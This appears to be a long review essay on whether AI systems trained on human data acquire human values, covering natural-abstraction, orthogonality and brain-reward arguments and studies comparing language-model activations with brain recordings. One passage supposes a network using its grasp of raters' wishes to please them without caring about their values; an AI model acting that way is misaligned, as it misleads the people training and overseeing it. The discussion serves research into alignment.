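*Alignment By Default* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies the convergence argument to human values. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to someone on the other side of a field, but its height and species might. A system with limited resources predicts better if it keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest. Wentworth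 thinks this is why many different networks develop a simple internal signal for trees. He gave a probability of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained to predict would also develop a simple representation of human values. He now claims only that the things people value are natural abstractions, and is agnostic about whether human values themselves are.

Wentworth doesn't think that having the concept is enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain everything there is to know about that person's values, he points out, but it wouldn't pick the values out as something to aim at. His route to an AI system that pursues human values has further steps:

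1. A network learns to predict and forms a simple representation of what people value.
2. Developers train it further on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy, because raters reward answers that look good to them.
3. The network does well on the data by using the representation of human values that it already has.
4. The data are accurate enough to point to human values, but noisy enough that the network gains nothing by modelling the raters' habits instead.

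Wentworth says that the window in step 4 may not exist. He gives the later steps a 10 to 20 per cent chance if step 1 succeeds, which makes 7 to 14 per cent overall. His estimate for the whole route is about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but he was making the case for the argument.

Step 3 is the weakest. A network that understands what its raters want can use that understanding to please them without caring about what they want, and the training data may look the same either way. The concept would be just as useful to a system that opposed human values.

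Yudkowsky also doubts step 1. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours for things like electrons, but to differ more when they depend on the thinker's own internal workings. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since an AI might have no equivalent of human mental effort, and he thinks values are another. Wentworth answers that such a concept might still be natural for a system that has to predict people, although the system would use it very differently than people do. His answer defends the claim that an AI would represent human values, but leaves open which values would drive its choices.

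### Orthogonality and the steering circuits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, no amount of shared knowledge guarantees shared aims. The previous section described a small example, in which networks trained on opposite values developed identical hidden layers. But the thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals a particular kind of training will usually produce, so someone who thinks that human text makes human-like goals likely can accept it.

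In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Steve Byrnes (2026), a physicist who moved into AI safety, gives a more specific account of how knowledge and motives can vary separately. He divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains innate reactions and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes argues that human and squirrel cortices run vaguely similar learning algorithms but learn different things largely because their rewards differ. In his deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem might reward high social status and the squirrel's might reward burying nuts. A machine-learning algorithm can likewise master chess or Go, depending on the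 data and the reward.

Byrnes supports the division with an argument about vision. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Evolution couldn't have wired this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which of its neurons will come to represent birds. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude detector. The same reasoning implies that the innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. Something has to connect a learned concept to a reward before anyone wants what the concept represents, and the concept could be the same whichever reward it was connected to.

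In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function themselves. Byrnes expects them to include a drive like curiosity, because he thinks a system needs one to become intelligent. He doesn't expect them to include social instincts by default, since someone would first have to work out how those function. A programmer might instead reward growth in a company's bank balance. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AI to have very unhuman motives unless people work to prevent it.

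Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts the same two-part picture, and its author had been proposing since 2016 that evolution gave the cortex many specialised training signals. There is less direct evidence for the source of motives than for the role of learning. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning part, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a lot of learning machinery, but they don't show where wants come from. The account also concerns a future AI whose reward function programmers write, whereas a language model learns first from text by people whose steering circuits were working normally. It could pick up some of the results of those circuits without having them.

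### Values in a linguistic world model

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, takes a position between Wentworth's and Byrnes's. He accepts that the brain has a learned model of the world and a reward system, but thinks most of what people call their values are concepts learned from their culture, mainly through language, and only loosely tied to innate drives. He calls the theory speculative and expects many details to be wrong.

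According to Millidge, a child's cortex learns value concepts the way it learns other concepts, by predicting what people say and do. People constantly talk about right and wrong, so these concepts become prominent. Praise, blame and association with words like "good" then lead the reward system to attach value to some of these concepts. When hunger and other basic needs are not pressing, people can plan by asking what they should do, and their answers draw on the learned concepts. The cortex also sends signals back to the reward areas, so a learned concept can affect what counts as rewarding, which is how people come to fear a snake but not a photograph of one.

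Similar representations matter more in this account than in any of the others, because value spreads from a concept to its neighbours. Suppose praise gives honesty a value of 1, and every other concept gets that value multiplied by its similarity to honesty. If keeping promises has a similarity of 0.8, it gets a value of 0.8 without anyone having praised it. An AI system with the same neighbourhoods that was rewarded for honesty would also come to value keeping promises. Agreement about neighbours is also the part of the convergence evidence that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction. But the reward still determines the sign, so if training punished honesty and gave it a value of −1, the same similarities would give keeping promises a value of −0.8.

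Millidge expects a network trained on human text to acquire human-like value concepts more or less by default. He thinks it will be harder to get reinforcement learning to attach the network's behaviour to those concepts, and to keep it attached when the system or other people search for loopholes. His early evidence was that ChatGPT took consistent political positions on questions he doubts its raters had scored. Its values seem to have spread from the concepts the raters did score to related ones, but OpenAI's data are confidential, so he was guessing. He also notes that users could talk the model out of its positions with elaborate prompts.

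Byrnes and Millidge therefore disagree mainly about which reward signals matter. Byrnes would study the innate circuits, and Millidge would study the learned reward signals in the cortex and the language concepts they act on. Neither expects a concept to drive behaviour before something connects it to reward or action.

### Findings that would favour each account

Base models are the clearest test of the shared-objective argument because they are trained only on prediction. The argument would be stronger if a base model made the same choices whatever character the prompt set up, and if those choices became more like people's as its prediction loss fell. If the choices instead changed with the character, as Yudkowsky's and janus's descriptions would both suggest, the model would be predicting someone else's goals.

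Researchers could test Wentworth's natural abstractions argument by measuring how much training it takes to instil different values in a model. They could train copies of one base model, with equal numbers of examples, to pursue ordinary human values, the exact opposite of those values, or a scrambled set in which approval and disapproval are assigned at random. If Wentworth is right, ordinary values should need fewer examples than scrambled ones and carry over better to new situations. If scrambled values were just as easy to instil, that would count against his argument. If opposite values were as easy to instil as ordinary ones, the shared concepts would not make a model more likely to adopt human goals, as Bostrom's thesis allows.

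Byrnes and Millidge both expect motives to change if the reward changes and the text stays the same, so that experiment wouldn't distinguish their accounts, but changing the text might. If researchers trained two base models on texts that associate honesty with different things and then gave both the same rewards, Millidge's account predicts that the models would extend the rewards to different concepts. In people, Byrnes's account would gain support if differences in the hypothalamus or brainstem changed how much someone cares about others without impairing their understanding of others. It would lose support if upbringing explained most of the variation in what people will give up comfort for, and innate differences explained little.

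## Studies that predict brain activity in vision and language

If brains and networks resemble each other because they share an objective, networks that do better on that objective should match the brain better. Neuroscientists tested this first with object recognition and later with predicting the next word.

### Object recognition in macaques

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded neural responses in two macaques, at 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex and 128 in V4, which provides most of the cortical input to inferior temporal cortex. The animals kept their gaze fixed while 5,760 pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The pictures showed objects from eight categories, such as chairs, faces and planes, at various sizes, positions and angles against unrelated backgrounds.

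The researchers then generated thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. The networks differed in 57 settings, including the number of layers. For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort the pictures using the network's outputs, and how well a linear regression on those outputs predicted the responses at each site in inferior temporal cortex. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks with random settings and 0.78 among about 2,000 others found by a search for good classifiers, although the search used no neural data.

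They also built a larger network, choosing its design by its performance on pictures of different objects. After correction for noise in the recordings, it predicted 48.5 per cent of the variance in inferior temporal cortex, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The third of its four layers predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. A hypothetical system with perfect knowledge of each picture's category did better than chance but significantly worse than the network, so the network's match to the brain involved more than sorting pictures into the right groups.

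Yamins and colleagues suggest that evolution and development shaped this part of cortex to recognise objects well, and that networks selected for the same ability arrive at similar representations. Their explanation is a shared task, and recognition is useful for many different goals. For example, a monkey has to recognise a piece of fruit whether it is hungry or has just eaten.

### Language models and the language areas

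Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, did a similar comparison with 43 language models. The simplest, such as GloVe, give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The most complex were transformers such as GPT-2, whose activations for a word depend on its context. The researchers used three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, electrode recordings from people reading sentences word by word, and fMRI from people listening to five-minute stories. They kept only the voxels, electrodes or regions in the language network, which responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

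GPT-2 XL, which Zada and colleagues also used, did best overall. It reached nearly 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on both reading datasets and 32 per cent on the stories. However, the ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. For the passages, the model's predictions therefore had a correlation of about 0.32 with the recorded activity, which accounts for roughly a tenth of its variance. For the stories, the correlation was about 0.06.

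The models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged across the datasets. No other language task that Schrimpf and colleagues tested showed this relationship, and they concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. But untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance once the researchers fitted the usual regression. They take this as a sign that a network's architecture contributes to its score. So a score above chance isn't evidence that a network acquired anything in training, let alone a goal.

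Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for predictions in the brain more directly. They used the recordings of the nine epilepsy patients who listened to the podcast. Separately, 50 volunteers guessed each word of the transcript before they saw it. They were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". How often the volunteers guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability that GPT-2 gave it.

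Although the patients had no instructions to predict anything, an encoding model could use a word's fixed vector to predict brain activity that occurred up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the guessed word, and the activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability.

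Neighbouring words are related in meaning, so a vector for the next word contains some information about the current one, which could make the brain seem to predict words when it doesn't. Goldstein and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing the information about the previous word, and again with random vectors that contained no information about meaning. The effect remained both times. I think this is better evidence that the brain predicts words than a correlation between brain scores and next-word accuracy, because it separates what listeners expected from what they heard.

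Context also improved the predictions. GPT-2's activations predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, while the fixed vectors predicted activity at 160. When the researchers replaced the activations for one occurrence of a word with those for another occurrence of the same word, the prediction scores fell substantially. They don't claim that GPT-2 and the brain process words by the same internal mechanisms.

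### Captions and visual cortex

A language model's activations can also predict the brain's responses to pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. The researchers gave MPNet, a language model adapted to represent whole sentences, five captions that other people had written for each photograph, but not the photographs themselves. MPNet's activations predicted responses across the higher visual areas. The researchers also used regression to predict MPNet's activations from brain activity, then looked up the closest match among 3.1 million captions. The matching captions described what the participants had seen fairly accurately.

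MPNet's representation of the full caption matched brain activity better than a list of the objects in the picture did, and better than the average of its representations of the separate words. Captions with scrambled word order matched brain activity about as well as the originals, and the activations for the two versions had a correlation of 0.91. The match therefore seems to depend on which things are in the scene and how they go together, and little on grammar. A vision network trained to produce the caption activations from the photographs matched brain activity even better than the caption activations themselves did.

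### Whether prediction explains the scores

The scores in language areas have two main explanations. The first is that brains and language models both work by predicting upcoming words. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) supports this explanation. The researchers recorded 102 people for two hours each with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, while the participants read 400 unconnected sentences. They compared many language models and found that a model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context.

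Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer the other explanation. To predict text well, a network has to learn features that are useful for many purposes, such as word meaning, grammatical role and topic. If the brain uses similar features for a purpose other than prediction, better predictors would still get higher brain scores. Either explanation would lead us to expect a correlation across models like the 0.44 that Schrimpf and colleagues found.

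Another of Schrimpf and colleagues' results fits the second explanation slightly better. The models' middle layers predicted brain activity best, and the output layer, where the model predicts the next word, did significantly worse. The first explanation could still be right if the brain predicts meanings, because the output layer has to predict an exact word. Goldstein and colleagues' evidence from before word onset holds under either explanation, since the brain could predict words all the time even if prediction isn't why language models get good brain scores.

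Some of the scores may also be too high because blood oxygen changes slowly, which makes scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. If researchers choose the test scans at random, most of them will have close neighbours in the training data, and a feature that contains only the time of each scan can score well. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) warned about this kind of overfitting. Researchers can avoid it by holding out a whole stretch of the recording for testing.

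### One story in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The recordings came in nine runs of about ten minutes, and the researchers trained each encoding model on eight runs and tested it on the ninth. Most of the activations used to predict brain activity came from mBERT, a transformer trained on many languages. The prediction scores were significant in much the same brain regions for all three languages.

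The researchers then tested two possible reasons for differences between the model's layers. One was surprisal, the −ln p that a language model's training reduces. The other was intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions along which a set of activations varies locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimensionality of two, even when crumpled into a ball. Some researchers think that a layer matches the brain well because of how much it compresses or expands information, as measured by intrinsic dimensionality.

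The brain scores were best in the middle layers, but surprisal fell steadily from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth of 12 layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that brain scores probably reflect information, such as word meaning, that stays available throughout the model. They point out that the result doesn't rule out that the brain makes predictions.

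In the surprisal test, mBERT's surprisal is a poor substitute for a listener's own surprise. mBERT learned to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, so its surprisal depends on words that a listener hasn't heard yet. There also wasn't much of a pattern to explain, because most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in most brain regions.

Yang and colleagues also found that FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, predicted the brain as well as mBERT or slightly better in all three languages, whereas Goldstein and colleagues had found an advantage for context. The difference may come partly from the amount of context, since mBERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while GPT-2 received up to 1,024 tokens. The story's simple grammar and the slowness of fMRI, which can't follow individual words, may also contribute. Context did help within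 mBERT. In 46 of 416 brain regions, its last layer explained variance that its context-free input layer couldn't, and the reverse was true in none.

### Stricter controls

The strongest challenge to the brain scores comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, a preprint by a single author that reanalyses data derived from earlier recordings. Jia requires a match between a language model and a brain to pass four tests:

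1. The model's activations have to predict held-out brain activity better than simple baselines and better than the best of a set of control features. The controls include random numbers, activations shifted in time and activations from shuffled text.
2. The model's pattern of scores across brain sites has to resemble the way that brain sites relate to one another.
3. Removing a particular kind of information from the model, such as surprisal, has to harm the prediction of the matching brain responses more than it harms others.
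4. The score has to come close enough to the reliability of the brain data itself.

Jia combined the results into 146 comparisons, and none passed any of the four tests. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 predictive comparisons beat the simple baselines, but none of these beat the best control.

To check that the tests could detect a real match, Jia repeated the second test with a brain recording in place of the language model. In Brain Treebank, which contains recordings from people watching films, one run passed as a match for another on all nine summary measures. In the podcast recordings, one patient's brain passed as a match for another's on none of the nine. So in the podcast data, a language model could fail the test even if it resembled a listener's brain as closely as another listener's brain does. The main text reports this control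 only for those two datasets, which supplied 12 of the 146 comparisons, while the other 134 came from a set of MEG recordings.

The first test also favours the controls. Each real score has to beat the highest of about eight control scores, which tends to be high by chance. If the eight scores vary independently around the same average, the highest will be about 1.4 standard deviations above it, so a model that is slightly better than the controls will often lose. One control mixes up the labels of the model's layers, and it is especially hard to beat if layers score as similarly as Yang and colleagues found. However, when Jia left out each type of control in turn, still no comparison passed all the tests. Random and time-shifted features were also among the controls that won most often, and losing to them is harder to excuse because they contain no correctly timed information about the words.

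Jia's analysis may also have been too insensitive to detect effects that other methods find. Only 35 of its 414 predictive comparisons had positive raw correlations, whereas Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-2 significantly predicted 208 electrodes. The six models were small, too, ranging from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and Jia says that larger ones might pass. I treat the preprint as good evidence that a raw brain score is not enough, but as weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing specific in common.

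Other recent work supports a closer match. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) used electrode recordings and found that the order of the layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 corresponded to the timing of activity in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. fMRI would probably miss a sequence this fast, which may explain why Yang and colleagues saw no clear order. A 2026 review, *Linguistics and human brain*, reports that surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to language, including the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word. These results are evidence that brains and language models share some steps in processing words, and perhaps prediction as well.

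### What the participants were doing

On the most favourable reading, language models match the brain as closely as the noise allows because both predict upcoming words. That would mean the two systems extract much of the same information from a sentence or a picture, but it wouldn't tell us whether they share preferences, because none of these experiments measured preferences. The macaques looked at a fixed point. The people in Doerig and colleagues' study pressed buttons to report whether they had seen a photograph before, and those who listened to *The Little Prince* answered four comprehension questions after each run. The closest Schrimpf and colleagues' study came to measuring behaviour was recording how long people took to read each word, which reflects how hard the word is to process.

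Yang and colleagues found significant brain scores in areas that matter for motivation, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, and two parts of the striatum, the caudate and putamen. The scores were small, averaging at most 0.038 in any large brain network. They could reflect memory or attention, and Yang and colleagues mostly connect the deeper regions with memory and following a sequence of events. Even if some of this activity tracked how pleasant a passage was, a brain score can't be used to distinguish a preference from its reverse.

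Doerig and colleagues' results don't cover preferences either. When they gave their encoding model new sentences about food, it predicted more activity in areas that respond to pictures of food, but they didn't analyze whether any participant wanted to eat.

The podcast contains a good example of the difference between predicting and wanting. A photographer puts his camera on a tripod and throws down some cookies "to try to entice the", and GPT-2 gives the next word, "monkeys", a probability of 0.82. Most listeners probably expect the same word, and they would expect it equally strongly whether they hoped he got the picture or wished he would leave the animals alone.

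## Experiments that change a network's training and measure the effect

Most studies compare brains with existing networks. A network with a high brain score usually differs from one with a low score in several ways, such as its size, its training text and how well it predicts words. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training copies of one network differently and running the same encoding model on the same recordings. Suppose one copy learns to give helpful answers and another unhelpful ones. If the copies then make different choices but have the same brain score, the score doesn't track what they pursue. A difference in score would be harder to interpret, because the training probably changed what the copies know as well as what they choose.

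The experiment also needs evidence that the training changed the network's aims. Researchers who work with brain scores have rarely collected this evidence, and most have instead changed something related, such as whether a model follows instructions.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is post-training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Given "Write a short paragraph about renewable energy", a base model might continue with another essay question, while a tuned model writes the paragraph.

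Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions. They used three sets of fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, listening to stories, and reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Instruction tuning raised the brain score by 6.2 per cent on average, which would take a score of 0.30 to about 0.32.

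To find out where the gain came from, Aw's team trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion adjustable weights, on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and a second copy on the responses alone. Both copies' scores rose, and the first copy's rose further, so at least some of the gain came from the extra text. The rest may come from learning to follow instructions, but the second copy also had less to learn from. Across all the models, the brain score correlated at 0.81 with performance on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the team suggests that better access to world knowledge explains the gain. Tuning generally did not improve the match between how hard a word was for the models to predict and how slowly people read it.

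Later studies disagree about whether the gain is real. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) found higher similarity to fMRI recordings after alignment training, which is meant to bring a model's answers into line with human values, and concluded that this training mattered more than size. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions of brain activity improved as the base LLaMA models grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but that tuned and base models of the same size did equally well. It used recordings of 50 English speakers who read five science articles in the scanner, one sentence at a time. It made its predictions from each model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one, rather than from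 activations.

Gao's team also checked that the tuning had changed the models. They put a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" in front of each sentence and measured how the attention weights within the sentence shifted. The weights shifted significantly in the tuned models but not in the base models. Putting five random words in front of the sentence produced no such difference between the two groups. The tuning had therefore changed how the models responded to requests, but the brain score didn't reflect this change.

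This is close to the informative outcome, in which behaviour changes and the score stays the same, but responding to a request is only loosely related to having an aim. The participants were also only reading. Gao and colleagues point out that tuned models might fit better if the people in the scanner were following instructions too, and that no suitable public recordings exist. On the closest data they had, scans of people answering comprehension questions about a Chinese audiobook, the base version of an 8-billion-weight model scored slightly higher than the tuned one (0.219 against 0.211), while at 70 billion weights the tuned version scored higher (0.259 against 0.243).

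The effect of size is better supported. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found it with natural speech in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. In *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) notes that the effect persists when researchers reduce the larger models to the same number of dimensions as the smaller ones, so it doesn't come just from the regression having more inputs. The scores in Gao's study did change with size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why they didn't change with tuning.

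Neither team's findings provide evidence of shared aims. If Gao's team is right, the score doesn't reflect a change in how a model treats requests, and if Aw's team is right, the score rises along with knowledge. Most of the tuned models in these studies also learned by imitating example responses. Only a few had any training on reward, such as StableVicuna-13B in Aw's study, which had some further training with people's ratings as the reward.

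### Prediction, correctness labels and reward

A more controlled experiment varied the learning signal. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults a miniature language called Brocanto2, whose 13 words describe the pieces and moves of a board game. The participants heard phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical, and saw a tick or a cross after each answer. They practised for seven days, and the researchers scanned their brains on the first day.

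The researchers also trained small networks with the same two-layer design on the same language. One learned to predict the next word, and another learned to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, using the same −ln p loss for the correct label. A third made the same judgments but learned by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. In the method's basic form, the network picks an answer at random according to its current probabilities, and the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to r∇ln p. Here r is the reward, p is the probability of the answer the network picked, and ∇ln p is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more likely, so a rewarded answer becomes more probable.

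The researchers compared the networks with the scans using representational similarity analysis (RSA), controlling for sentence length, experimental block and the similarities in an untrained network.

| Learning signal | Performance on its own task | Match with brain activity on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 91% of the sentences it generated were new and grammatical | Largest share of unique variance; significant in cortex and in deeper structures |
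| Correctness labels | 100% of judgments correct | Significant mainly in language areas and the default mode network |
| Reward | About 96% of judgments correct | None significant |

The network trained on labels and the one trained on reward learned the same task almost equally well, but only the one trained on labels matched the brain. So the similarity score depended on how a network had learned, not just on what it had learned to do. The participants were learning from feedback on their answers, which the network trained on labels had never received.

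The deeper structures that the prediction network matched include the nucleus accumbens, which is in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's valuation circuitry. So a network trained without reward had a significant match in a reward area, while the network that learned from reward had none. A match in a reward area therefore isn't by itself a sign that a network was trained with reward, let alone that it has human motives.

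There are reasons to be cautious in interpreting the reward network's failure. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small match, although the average of ten copies trained from different starting weights also showed none. The labels network was unreliable, as its maps of matching brain areas had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13 between copies, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction network. The prediction network also trained only on grammatical sentences, while the labels network trained on ungrammatical ones too. The researchers also compared networks that had finished learning with people on their first day. Yang, Yu and colleagues don't take the result to rule out a role for reinforcement learning in how people learn languages.

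Yang's team also used the first day's data to predict how well each person would judge new sentences on the seventh day. They trained a separate network for each participant on that person's early answers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the later results. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the training also included brain activity associated with the labels network. Adding brain activity associated with the prediction network did not significantly improve on the answers alone, even though that network best matched the group. The team lists motivation among the possible causes of differences between learners but did not measure it.

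### Raising and lowering a brain score on purpose

Researchers can also change a model's brain-similarity score directly and measure the effect on its behaviour. Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion weights. They used brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They gave each model two outputs, one that predicted words and one that predicted the reader's brain activity, and trained both at once.

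1. The brain output learned to predict the voxels from the model's activations.
2. In ordinary training, the error from that output would flow back and make the activations more useful for predicting the brain. A gradient reversal layer multiplied this signal by −1, so the activations became less useful.
3. The word output continued to learn as usual, which kept the model's language ability from collapsing.

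The brain part of the objective used the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. An exactly reversed prediction has as high a squared correlation as an accurate one, so the training had to remove the information about brain activity rather than flip the sign of the predictions. As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies the same way but with the brain scans in shuffled order, and these copies kept their brain scores.

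The researchers kept only the pairs of models in which one model's brain score had fallen significantly and the two models' ability to predict words did not differ significantly. They gave both models more than 200 tests of syntax, word forms, meaning, reasoning and discourse. The models with lowered brain scores did significantly worse overall in the BERT and Llama versions. The GPT-2 results were weaker, with a p-value of 0.055 on *Harry Potter* and no consistent pattern on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the brain information. Models trained towards the brain recordings did better than the other retrained models in every area of language.

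The experiment is good evidence that a brain score reflects something a language model uses, or at least something useful for language. For each test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's representations and measured how much linguistic information it could extract, which is close to what similarity measures detect in principle. Merlin and Toneva mention that models with a closer match to the brain may be safer and more trustworthy, but none of their tests had a model choose between outcomes. If a model lost some of its grasp of syntax, these tests would not show whether any preferences it had also changed.

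### Models specialised by subject

Averaging over the whole brain can also hide changes that differ between regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six specialised versions of each of three language models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and one for reasoning. In one set of experiments, they trained each version on text from its domain. In another, they left the weights unchanged and added a prompt telling the model to focus on the domain.

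For each domain, the researchers took the brain regions that earlier fMRI studies had linked to it, such as the areas active when people think about other people. They then ranked the six versions by how well each predicted activity inside those regions compared with outside them. If specialisation made no difference, the matching version would rank 3.5 out of 6 on average. For LLaMA-3-8B, specialised with prompts and tested on brain recordings of people listening to stories, the average rank was 1.94. The matching versions ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and 12 of these results were individually significant. Prompts that made the model an expert on zebra stripes or typewriter repair, and training on text rewritten in pirate English, did not have a comparable effect.

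Overall prediction accuracy barely changed, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the effect. Instruction tuning could also change the match in some regions and not others, which slightly weakens the evidence from it. But Gao's team compared base and tuned models across the brain and found no region with a significant difference.

One of the six domains is social, but none concerns emotion or reward. Sourati and colleagues' social version became better at predicting activity in the brain regions that people use to think about others. Understanding other people includes knowing what they want, which is represented value, but the experiment didn't test whether the social version cared more about anyone. Since a prompt was enough to produce the shift, it most likely made information the model already had more prominent in its activations. Work on models fine-tuned on moral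 judgments belongs with the studies of social and moral tasks.

### Learning human values from human-like similarities

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) reports the experiment that most directly connects representations with choices. It measures similarity to people using human judgments of how alike two actions are, rather than brain recordings. The researchers gave simple learning agents a fixed table of similarities between actions and let them discover by trial and error which actions people approve of. In the motivating example, a household robot steals some candy and gets a mild penalty. It should then avoid both stealing candy and other things its owner would find similar and wrong, before it has tried them.

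One of the agents uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions that already have ratings:

prediction = kᵀK⁻¹y

Here y lists the ratings so far, K is the table of similarities among the rated actions, and k lists the similarities between the new action and each of them. With two rated actions, each with a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula becomes c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + s), where s is the similarity between the two and c is the new action's similarity to each. Suppose stealing candy has a rating of −1, stealing a pen has −2, and s is 0.5. An agent that considers stealing a bicycle fairly similar to both, with c = 0.6, predicts 0.6 × (−3)/1.5, or −1.2. An agent that sees little resemblance, with c = 0.1, predicts −0.2, and is much more likely to try stealing a bicycle to find out its rating. Wynn and colleagues show in simplified cases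 like this one that the prediction error grows as the agent's similarities differ more from the person's. Errors in c also matter more than errors in s.

They tested this first in simulations with 50 actions, each with a morality score between −3 and 3. In each round an agent saw ten actions, picked one and received a noisy reward centred on its score. The agent chose by Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and picking the highest, so it still tried actions it was unsure about. The researchers corrupted the similarity tables to different degrees over more than 2,300 runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) reported that the table's accuracy correlated with the average reward at 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the type of agent, and with the number of immoral actions at −0.70 to −0.80. Agents with badly corrupted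 tables did worse than agents with no table.

For the test with human judgments, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and others judged how similar pairs of actions were. The agents' similarity tables came from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four GPT models that rated the similarity of each pair. Each agent learned from 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like tables earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions in both phases. The pattern held for most of the ten qualities that people rated, including honesty and fairness. For the difficulty of an action, however, a human-like table made no significant difference to choices among new actions. The researchers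 suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

These agents choose actions, and the reward determines which ones, so we can learn more about motivation from this experiment than from a brain score. It supports Millidge's idea that value spreads from one concept to its neighbours. But here too the reward determines whether a value is positive or negative. Reversing the two ratings in the example gives the bicycle theft a predicted value of +1.2. In the simulations, the researchers set the similarity of two actions to 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the actions' morality scores. This similarity stays the same if every score changes sign. Given the opposite rewards, an agent with a perfect similarity table would therefore learn to prefer the worst actions as quickly as it learned to prefer the best.

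Human-like similarities make some values easier to learn than others. In a control experiment, Wynn's team rewarded agents for the number of characters in each description, and the human similarity table was no longer the best one. The experiment resembles the comparison between ordinary and scrambled values that would test Wentworth's argument, and he would expect this result. The result suggests that a system with human concepts would learn human values, or their exact opposites, faster than arbitrary ones. The researchers call similarity to human representations "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values. Their ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the agents were far simpler than a language model, whose representations change as it learns.

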